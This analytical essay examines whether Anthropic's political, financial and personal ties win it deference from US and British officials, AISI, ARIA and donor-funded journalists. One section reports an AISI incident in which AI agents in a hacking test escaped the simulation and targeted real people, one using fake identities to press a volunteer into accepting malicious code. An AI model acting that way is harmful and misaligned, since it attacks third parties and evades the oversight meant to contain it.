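Anthropic has also sought help from Republicans. In February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell to its board. He was a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term and, before that, chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, according to Anthropic (2026). The company also hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with links to Trump, and gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association in May, the Revolving Door Project found. It spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million.

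Anthropic also recruited Harrison Fields, who was a White House deputy press secretary from January to August 2025. The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* reports that Anthropic used him as a consultant and that he denied being on its staff or lobbying for it. The article gives conflicting dates for when the work began. It cites another outlet's finding that the work started in 2025, but says Anthropic confirmed a relationship since 2024, before he joined the White House. It doesn't report that Anthropic paid him while he worked at the White House.

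Some of this recruitment followed a public quarrel. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay warning about unpredictable AI systems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, called it fearmongering that was hurting start-ups. He accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, by which he meant frightening governments into passing rules that would burden its competitors. The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. *Anthropic Wants Power Reserved for Elected Officials*, an article on the partisan blog Independent Sentinel, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted to bring in regulation "through Blue states like California".

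Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic and the White House agreed on most AI policy, and he kept calling for enforceable federal safeguards. "When we agree, we say so. When we don't, we propose an alternative," he wrote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026).

SB 53, the California law at the centre of this argument, doesn't fit the accusation well. Anthropic supported the law, but its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but very few start-ups. A law can still help a company that wants it, for example by making customers trust the whole industry more, but this one did little to stop small competitors from growing.

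Sacks later made a similar charge against OpenAI. In July 2026 he called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that was trying to eliminate open-source competition, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. By then the argument no longer depended on anything specific to Anthropic, such as its founders' friends or its links to effective altruism.

Sacks's original accusation also shows that Anthropic could count on little deference at the top of the federal government, since he was the president's own AI adviser. That may be why he pointed to the states. In California, the question is whether Cuéllar's working group or state legislators gave Anthropic's views more weight than those of companies that opposed the law. Cuéllar's later job makes that a reasonable question, but it doesn't show whether they did.

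### The Pentagon dispute and the June 2026 order

Twice in 2026, federal officials went against Anthropic's interests, which is not what one would expect if the company's network gave it real power over the government.

In February Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk to national security", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued. The Daily Beast reports that a federal judge in California blocked the wider ban in March, but that an appeals court declined in April to pause the Pentagon's own action.

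The second clash came in June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, saying it had 90 minutes to act, according to Thubron's *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks*. It later restored limited access with nationality checks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks and said the company had addressed the government's concerns.

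Officials gave reasons for the June order that were unrelated to Anthropic's politics. In The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, two anonymous White House officials said they had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more had received it. They said Anthropic took days to name the others, which included a South Korean telecommunications company with suspected ties to China. Amazon then reported a security flaw in the new model. A person close to Anthropic replied that the company had not withheld the name and had quickly revoked that firm's access.

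The administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, Transformer reported, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. The difference could reflect hostility to Anthropic, problems specific to Mythos, or both. Hegseth had shown some hostility in February, when he accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) contrasts his public disdain for Anthropic with the more moderate approach of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On either explanation, the senior officials involved did not trust Anthropic more than the evidence justified.

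Personal relations did seem to matter, though to Anthropic's disadvantage. Thubron writes that, according to Wired's sources, Amodei had been difficult to talk to and had not listened to the administration's concerns. Talks reportedly improved once another co-founder, Tom Brown, and the head of public policy, Sarah Heck, took over. The two sides were also working through technical questions about the safeguards then, so the change of negotiators may have helped less than it appears. If it did help, officials were responding to how much they liked the negotiator, which is also how social trust is supposed to produce deference.

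It is harder to say whether the former officials Anthropic hired made a difference. They may have helped shorten the June ban, since Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access, but neither Transformer nor Axios reports that a former official persuaded them to do so. Anthropic may also have hired Republicans because it was already in trouble, in which case the hires would coincide with harsh treatment even if they helped. Employing 14 former Biden officials could also have hurt the company with a Republican White House.

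Amazon's part in the June order is a reason not to infer loyalty from money. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main backers and stood to lose if the company did badly, yet it reported the security flaw to the government. It also had its own customers to protect, which may have mattered more to it than its stake.

However, Hegseth, Lutnick and Bessent did not come from the community that Anthropic's founders share with some AI safety researchers, so their toughness in the two clashes is weak evidence about officials who did. The institute's scientists would be a better test. Fall's office appears to have tested the June model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the decision. If the institute's advice ever becomes public, it would show whether scientists with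 friends at Anthropic judged the risk to be lower than their other colleagues did.

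## Britain's safety institute and the Downing Street advisers who joined Anthropic

Britain's AISI is a better place than its American counterpart to look for deference among government scientists, because it still publishes its findings on named companies' models. It also has high-level ties to Anthropic. Its first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of the company. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic, and Liam Booth-Smith and Matt Clifford, who also worked in Downing Street, took jobs at the company.

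### Staff, pay and powers

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. They came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google. Employees other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty".

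People who accept such a pay cut probably take AI's risks seriously, which gives them a reason to test every lab's models hard. But their tours of duty end, and AI labs are obvious next employers for people good at breaking safeguards. Like the patent examiners, testers might go easy on every lab that could hire them.

AISI has no regulatory power, so it can't demand a model before release, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their best models. It publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. The Star reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its testers therefore don't spare Anthropic entirely, but a finding that every model is flawed does each company little harm, because customers can't use it to choose between them.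 It takes more independence to report that one company's model did much worse than another's.

Early access to models also matters to ministers. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government that boasts about its access has something to lose if a lab withdraws it, as does a newspaper that has been getting exclusives.

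### Ian Hogarth's Anthropic shares

Hogarth became chair in June 2023, when the institute was still a government taskforce, and he held shares in several AI companies at the time. Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out what he agreed with the department's most senior official:

- He would hold no investments directly related to the institute's work. He sold his shares in Anthropic and two other AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from a fourth, Stability AI.
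- He would stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest.
- He would not share non-public information from the job with outside interests.
- He could keep working for Plural, an investment firm, but would stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope.

The agreement also fixed the price of the shares he sold at their value when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened to Anthropic after his appointment, including his own actions.

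The sale probably cost Hogarth a great deal. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, according to The Star, and $965 billion, about 241 times as much, after a funding round in May 2026, according to Free Times' *Anthropic Names Matt Clifford Managing Director of International Affairs* (2026). The register doesn't give the size of Hogarth's stake, but a stake worth £100,000 at the $4 billion valuation would have been worth about £24 million by May 2026 if it had grown in line with the company. A real stake would have grown more slowly, because existing shares become a smaller part of the company each time it issues new ones to raise money. If the older shareholders' portion had halved, the stake would have been worth about £12 million. Hogarth told the New York Times that he had a mortgage and that the choice was "expensive", but the right one.

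Britain dealt with the tie at the start and published the terms, which is a stronger safeguard than those in some of the American cases. Moskovitz and Tuna only moved their stake into a non-profit vehicle, and the US government announced Paul Christiano's job without mentioning his seat on Anthropic's trust.

Selling shares in a company doesn't remove the good opinion that led someone to buy them. If Hogarth's opinion of Anthropic affected AISI's work, the institute should have treated Anthropic more leniently than OpenAI, which his register doesn't list as a holding. The Star still described him as chair in May 2026, so the institute's later reports are relevant to this comparison.

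### The February 2025 memorandum

The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 14 February 2025. Its terms are summarised in the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak, by the watchdog that vetted jobs for former ministers and senior officials. The memorandum is not binding and covers five kinds of work:

1. Anthropic and the government would explore how Claude could help people find public information and use services online.
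2. They would develop good practice for using advanced AI in the public sector.
3. Anthropic would work with AISI on research into what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose.
4. The government would use Anthropic's data on how people use AI to study effects on jobs and the economy.
5. Anthropic's tools would support British start-ups, universities and other organisations.

The first and third items are in tension because they make Anthropic both a possible supplier to the government and a research partner of the institute that tests its models. A bad test result could embarrass ministers who had just promoted the company's products. In July 2025 AISI also launched a research project on safeguards with Anthropic, Amazon and a Canadian government counterpart, among others. Joint research can help testers understand a model better, but it also means they get to know the people whose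 work they judge.

Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar agreements with the government. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed measurable results with the three companies under their memoranda. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied that the agreements were meant to support cooperation with industry, and pointed to the published texts. The government was courting AI companies generally, and would have had economic reasons to do so even if nobody in Whitehall had trusted Anthropic's safety promises.

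### The August 2026 incident report

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a computer during a test of models' hacking skills. AISI had given AI agents, which are models that can carry out a long task by themselves, a hacking challenge on simulated networks. The agents had access to the open internet, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. Some agents had gone beyond the simulation and targeted real people and organisations.

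In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press a volunteer into accepting the code, but the volunteer refused. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm. The report counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs, which used seven models.

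| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The gap may exaggerate the difference between the models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. But AISI said near the top of its report that "almost all" of the behaviour came from Anthropic's model. Someone at the institute who wanted to protect Anthropic could have published only the total, so that readers would assume both companies' models were equally at fault.

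The institute had other reasons to be open. GitHub, the website where much of this happened, and some of the people the agents had targeted knew about the incident, so AISI could hardly have kept it secret. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had also admitted by then that its agents had escaped test environments and breached other organisations. The report therefore damaged Anthropic less than it would have if it had been the first news of such behaviour.

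AISI also took some of the blame. It said that it had configured the task wrongly in some runs, so that the task appeared to agents to have no solution within the rules. It said too that it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch this kind of test in real time. These admissions could serve as an excuse for Anthropic, but AISI added that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. An institute anxious to please the company could easily have left that out.

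The report is good evidence that AISI will publish bad news about Anthropic, including a comparison that favours its main rival. It is weaker evidence that AISI would publish findings that outsiders would not otherwise learn of. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed further incidents the same day. AISI plans a review by METR, the evaluator that grew out of Christiano's testing project. METR has the right skills but belongs to the same small field, so adding a reviewer from ordinary computer security would help.

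### The models that AISI did not get to test

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026, four weeks after AISI's report. AISI had not tested it. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access before release, and IT Pro notes that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The fullest account of the Financial Times report, Minval Politika's Russian-language *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, quotes an unnamed British government source who said that national security officials feared permanently losing access to the most advanced models.

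The government was much calmer in public. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the report in the House of Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safer. He added that he had given the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table. His answer, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, does not refer to Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

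That answer may not show deference, even though the government did not criticise Anthropic or ask it to explain. The government had no power to demand the model and had good reason to want the next one, so an official with no friends at Anthropic might have chosen the same words. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and he wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. A legal power to test would make social deference easier to detect, because officials would no longer need to be polite to get a model.

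The officials in the Financial Times story suspected that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation. The timing could also suggest that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its August report. Anthropic declined to comment, but it had said the week before that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, at home and abroad. The administration had already ordered foreign users cut off in June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described that order as possibly "the tip of the spear".

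Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also limited the earlier Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet AISI could still test that model. Neither explanation fits this neatly. Something must have changed between the two releases, possibly American policy or Anthropic's attitude to AISI.

Later reports point more toward American policy. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test either company's new models. OpenAI had little reason to punish AISI, whose August report had been much more positive about its model, but pressure from Washington could affect both companies. If the reports are right, a quarrel between AISI and Anthropic probably isn't the whole explanation.

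Labs can also influence what the public learns about their models by refusing to give testers access, which means there is no report. They can shut out private evaluators as well as AISI, but AISI could survive losing a lab's cooperation because the government pays for it. It would have much less to publish, though, and its scientists must know that when they decide how to word a finding.

Parliament could check whether the institute has become too close to the companies, but one committee had trouble arranging a meeting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had left a July request unconfirmed until September and then proposed a date when MPs were away. Byrne wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and jobs. The delay may only reflect a busy summer, since AISI was also investigating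 its own security incident.

### Liam Booth-Smith and Rishi Sunak

Booth-Smith was Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street until the Conservatives lost power in July 2024. The following June, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments published its *Advice Letter* (2025) on his move to Anthropic. The committee considered whether the job might be a reward for something he had done in office, whether he knew secrets that would help the company, and whether he could get it unfair access to ministers.

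The committee judged that there was limited risk of the job being a reward. Booth-Smith said he had encountered Anthropic only once in office, in May 2023, when he observed a meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He said he had not spoken at the meeting or to anyone from Anthropic afterwards. The Cabinet Office confirmed the contact and said he had taken no part in decisions specific to the company. He had also applied for an advertised job. The committee thought his knowledge was losing its value because he had been out of office for more than 11 months and the government had changed.

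The committee was more concerned about his influence, because he was to work in external affairs for Anthropic, which was expanding in Britain and wanted to sell to the government. It therefore advised that he have no contact with the British government on the company's behalf for two years after leaving office. He could still reply to ministers or officials who contacted him first, so former colleagues could ask his opinion.

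Sunak's case was harder to judge because, as prime minister, he had been responsible for all government policy. He had made AI safety a priority, hosted an international summit on it in 2023 and set up the institute. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments acknowledged that some of his policies could be seen as helping a company like Anthropic, but concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. He had taken no decision specific to Anthropic, according to the Cabinet Office, and had never met the company one to one. He said Anthropic contacted him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition.

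| | Booth-Smith | Sunak |
|---|---|---|
| Role at Anthropic | Full-time, in external affairs | Part-time senior adviser |
| Contact with the British government for Anthropic | None for two years, unless the government starts it | He may not start any for two years |
| Limits on advice for two years | Nothing on policies he had specific responsibility for in Downing Street | Only strategy, economics and geopolitics, where these don't conflict with his time as prime minister |

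Neither Sunak nor Booth-Smith could use privileged government information, and for two years neither could lobby the British government for Anthropic or advise the company on government contracts. Booth-Smith also could not lobby contacts he had made in other governments and organisations to win business for Anthropic. Sunak said he would give his pay to The Richmond Project, a charity he set up with his wife, which weakens any suggestion that he took the job for money.

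The two-year limits expired in July 2026, but the ban on using privileged information has no end date. Parliamentary rules against paid lobbying also apply to Booth-Smith while he sits in the Lords and to Sunak while he sits in the Commons. The watchdog relied partly on what the applicants told it. The Cabinet Office could check their meetings and decisions, but not whether they privately hoped for a job at Anthropic. No public evidence suggests that either man expected one while he was in office.

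Sunak's policy does not seem to have favoured Anthropic in particular. He gave AISI no power to demand models, which suited the labs, but the voluntary approach also applied to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so any undue trust extended to all three. His government had published its "pro-innovation" plan for AI in March 2023, two months before the meeting with the three chief executives, and AISI still had no regulatory power under a Labour government in 2026.

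The New York Times traces the institute to that meeting. Sunak recalled that the executives told him there how fast AI was advancing, so the companies' own warnings helped persuade him that someone should test their models. He told the newspaper in 2026 that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The Star's version of the article mentions Hogarth's old Anthropic shares but not Sunak's job with the company. His remark hardly favoured Anthropic, but the newspaper should have disclosed the job.

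### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Clifford advised Sunak and his successor Keir Starmer, and he wrote the government's 2025 plan for AI. He also helped create the taskforce that became AISI. From 2022 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious scientific research, much of it involving AI. In 2026 he tried to keep that post while working for Anthropic.

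| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Government officials learn that Clifford intends to join Anthropic |
| August | The business department agrees measures to manage the conflict |
| 2 September | His appointment as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs becomes public |
| 4 September | Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, writes to the AI minister about it |
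| 6 September | Clifford decides to resign from ARIA |
| 7 September | He announces his resignation, and Byrne sends the business secretary six questions |
| 18 September | The science minister replies to Onwurah |
| 6 November | The agreed end of his time as chair |

Onwurah called the two roles "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In the same letter, she asked whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so she was pressing the government about OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Clifford said he was resigning so that his new job would not become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026), but the Guardian reported that pressure from MPs had forced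 him out.

The conflict was partly commercial, because ARIA pays for a licence to use Anthropic's technology, as it does with other AI suppliers. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and no access to them. ARIA's executives handled the discussions separately, with outside lawyers. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that nobody has accused him of doing anything improper and that no evidence suggests he did. Assurances from ARIA and Anthropic are not an independent check, but critics have not contradicted them.

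McDonald (2026), the science minister's letter to Onwurah, says that the August measures kept Clifford out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and protected information he had obtained at ARIA. Clifford agreed to stay for a further two months while the department began looking for a successor. For that period the minister, Chris McDonald, listed five safeguards:

- Clifford would stay out of discussions and decisions, including on funding, that could benefit Anthropic disproportionately.
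- He would not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA would control what sensitive information it shared.
- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic.
- He would not use his position as chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He would consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties at ARIA, and report any concern early.

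The ban on partnerships is the strongest of these safeguards because it binds the whole agency. When a chair recuses himself, the remaining staff still know where he works and may not want to turn down his employer. With a ban, they never face that choice. ARIA also had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

Onwurah had asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal. McDonald didn't answer that in his letter, though he said he had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the rules. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked the government to publish its assessment of the conflict. McDonald summarised the measures without giving the reasoning behind them.

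The August decision was more lenient than the one in Hogarth's case. In 2023 officials had Hogarth sell his Anthropic shares before they considered his conflict of interest settled. Three years later, officials were willing to let the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, take a senior job at Anthropic. There is good reason to treat the cases differently, since Hogarth's institute tested Anthropic's models and ARIA only bought its products. But a salaried executive has a stronger continuing interest in a company than an investor who has sold their shares.

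Officials may have been lenient with Clifford because they trusted him, as he had worked with two prime ministers and chaired ARIA from the start. That would resemble cultural capture, although they would have been trusting a colleague rather than Anthropic, which would have benefited from that trust. They may also have thought that ARIA could not easily replace him. Comparing his case with that of another agency chair who joined OpenAI or Google, or one whom officials barely knew, would help to separate these explanations.

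It is also unclear whether the prospect of a job affected anything Clifford did in government. McDonald says when officials learned of his plan, but not when he and Anthropic began to discuss it. Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*, a Greek report, says Clifford left Downing Street about a year before the announcement, so he may still have been advising Starmer when the government signed its memorandum with Anthropic. Neither committee chair alleged that he was involved in the memorandum. The government also signed memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so his later job is weak evidence of favouritism.

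Critics have a better case about what Clifford can do now. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told the Guardian that taking detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company could weaken the government's position later. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, argues that British start-ups now have to compete with a well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion. Clifford's new role includes dealing with the British government, according to Dnews, whereas Booth-Smith had to wait two years before he could contact it for Anthropic. McDonald's letter covers only ARIA, not any limits on Clifford's dealings with his former Downing Street colleagues.

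### Whom Anthropic's rivals hired

Other AI companies have recruited from the same circle. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, held a senior job at Meta from 2018 to 2025. George Osborne, a former chancellor, works for OpenAI. Sunak advises Microsoft as well as Anthropic. In the United States, OpenAI has hired more former Biden officials than Anthropic has. British politicians and advisers evidently take jobs at AI companies whether or not they have a special regard for Anthropic's safety promises.

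Anthropic does differ from its rivals in how closely its British recruits were involved with the institute that tests its models. Sunak founded AISI, Clifford helped to build it, and Booth-Smith ran Sunak's office when it opened. The August report suggests that these ties didn't give Anthropic a hold over AISI, since it singled out Anthropic's model while Sunak was advising the company. The ties didn't get AISI better treatment from Anthropic either. The company released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute a chance to test it, and announced Clifford's appointment the next day.

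## Donor-funded reporters in newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, trains journalists and pays them to cover AI in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian and NBC News. Each newsroom gets a full-time reporter without paying a salary. Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that also supported CSET and Horizon.

### Tarbell's donors and aims

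| Donor | Total given to Tarbell |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than $4.7 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | At least $1 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | At least $1 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 to $1 million |

The Coefficient Giving figure comes from an August 2026 Fox News report. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), an unsigned article hostile to Tarbell, cites that report and takes the next two figures from Tarbell's own list of supporters. The last figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell's smaller donors include economist Robert Shiller's family foundation, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

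Two of the largest donors have ties to early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away Jaan Tallinn's money.

These donors have other reasons to fund Tarbell besides newspapers' shortage of money. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the main donor, recommended $575,000 for the fellowship as part of its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", so at that time it saw the fellowship partly as a way to bring more people into that field. It later raised the sum to $999,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*.

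In a 2025 appeal for donations, the Tarbell Center said it wanted reporters to treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change, and every major newsroom to have a team that understood AI's "societal-scale risks". It hoped to support 10,000 articles by 2030. It saw journalists' scepticism about such risks as a problem, and said this was largely because they hadn't studied the evidence.

### How reporters become fellows

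The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes the process for the class that starts work in September 2027. Applicants take a work test, then interview with Tarbell and later with newsrooms. Successful applicants spend three months learning about AI and journalism, including a week together in person, then nine months as reporters. Newsrooms can extend a placement by a year.

Fellows in that class will earn $75,000 to $120,000. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years of professional experience, will earn $115,000 to $135,000. Pay has risen quickly. The 2025 appeal offered early-career journalists at most $70,000, and the top rate for senior fellows in 2026 was $110,000 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*).

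Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But it believes that journalists who understand the evidence on AI tend to worry more about it. If that is right, selecting for understanding would also select for worry, even if no interviewer asked what an applicant believed. Tarbell can be selective, since an employee put the number of applications at over 2,000 and the 2025 class had 16 fellows.

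*Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, an EA Forum post by the same employee, gives three reasons for not filling newsrooms with reporters who worry about human extinction. First, Tarbell is probably wrong about some things and would not find out if it supported only people who agreed with it. Second, critics would accuse it of manipulating journalism, and "they'd be right". Third, editors want far more articles about ordinary AI subjects than about extinction. Only the first reason is about fairness, but all three give Tarbell an incentive to fund a range of views.

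### What the firewall covers

Crosson says one firewall separates Tarbell's donors from its work and another separates Tarbell from the newsrooms. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media confirmed to Tani that fellows take instructions from their host newsrooms' editors. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

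These rules don't cover decisions Tarbell makes before a fellow starts work, such as which applicants to interview and what to teach. As with any editorial firewall, an editor who wants another free reporter next year can still guess what would please Tarbell. Asking newsrooms to disclose Tarbell's support is also weaker than requiring them to, as the NBC case shows.

In September 2026, Tarbell returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, a fundraising website, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted over the FTX fraud. This shows some concern for its reputation, though the sum was tiny compared with Coefficient Giving's grants.

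### The NBC article about OpenAI

NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow in September 2025. The following month it published the fellow's article about non-profits that accused OpenAI of using legal tactics to silence them. OpenAI had subpoenaed documents from several of its critics during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind their campaigns.

OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the author, not about the reporting, according to Tani. The Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks, was one of the groups in the article and also a Tarbell donor. NBC quietly added a note about the connection. The Washington Examiner mentions the note but not that NBC added it only after OpenAI complained.

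OpenAI was right that readers needed this information, because the Future of Life Institute was presenting itself as a victim and had helped fund the organisation that paid the reporter. Crosson told Tani that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. That is a fair reply to an attack on the article's accuracy, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a disclosure that Tarbell itself asks for.

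The donation probably doesn't explain why the article was critical. Several recipients had described their subpoenas in public, and Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that month that the company's conduct didn't look good, so reporters with no link to Tarbell could have written much the same article.

The article is also weak evidence about deference to Anthropic, which wasn't its subject. Someone could still argue that hard reporting on OpenAI helps its main rival. They would need an example of the same reporter going easier on Anthropic over something similar, and OpenAI is not reported to have offered one.

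### Why counting topics proves little

The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The topics it named included chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, models that mislead their users, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. It gave no counts and didn't compare the fellows with other technology reporters.

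Many of these topics are not special concerns of effective altruists. Critics often complain that the movement neglects bias and energy use in favour of speculative catastrophes, and critics of the Horizon fellowship told Politico much the same. If fellows write about everything people dislike about AI, their coverage looks more like ordinary technology journalism than work that reflects a donor's priorities.

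Even careful counts would be hard to interpret. Suppose 12 of a fellow's 30 articles are about safety or regulation. If other technology reporters at the same newspaper write 11 out of 30 on those topics, the fellowship has probably changed little. If they write four, the fellow clearly covers those topics more often, but the reason could be her own interests, her editor's assignments or her job description, since newspapers take on Tarbell fellows specifically to cover AI.

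The Washington Examiner itself says that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives editors a commercial reason to choose gloomy stories, whoever pays the reporter. The newspaper also found some positive articles. The fellow at the South China Morning Post, for example, wrote about a Chinese company that said AI had made its research more efficient, and days later about a study of how flattery by chatbots might harm mental health.

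A better test is to compare a former fellow's coverage before and after Tarbell's funding ended. The newsletter Understanding AI told subscribers in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* that Tarbell had supported Kai Williams's work until that Friday and that their subscriptions would now pay for it. His editor and subject stayed the same, so a sudden change in how he wrote about Anthropic would be hard to explain except by the change of funder. One reporter can't settle the question, but researchers could repeat the comparison many times, because 42% of former full-time fellows have journalism jobs at leading outlets, according to the Tarbell Center.

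The donors' money clearly increases AI coverage. NBC made large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its fellow started. The Washington Examiner argues that the funding gives the donors' concerns an unfair advantage. But more AI reporters can also mean more scrutiny of Anthropic, depending on what they write.

### Harsher on every lab or softer on one

Donors who think AI could kill everyone have good reason to want tough reporting on every company that builds it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have applied to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. A donor who considers Anthropic the safest lab, or who has shares in it, might want reporters to concentrate on its rivals. Both kinds of donor would welcome a critical article about OpenAI, so readers can tell the two influences apart only from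 coverage of Anthropic.

Moskovitz's public statements are closer to those of people who criticise all AI labs. Freedom Bunker reported that on the day Anthropic went public, he told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and urged all frontier labs to slow down. A funder who wanted gentle coverage of Anthropic would be unlikely to criticise the race it was part of on that day.

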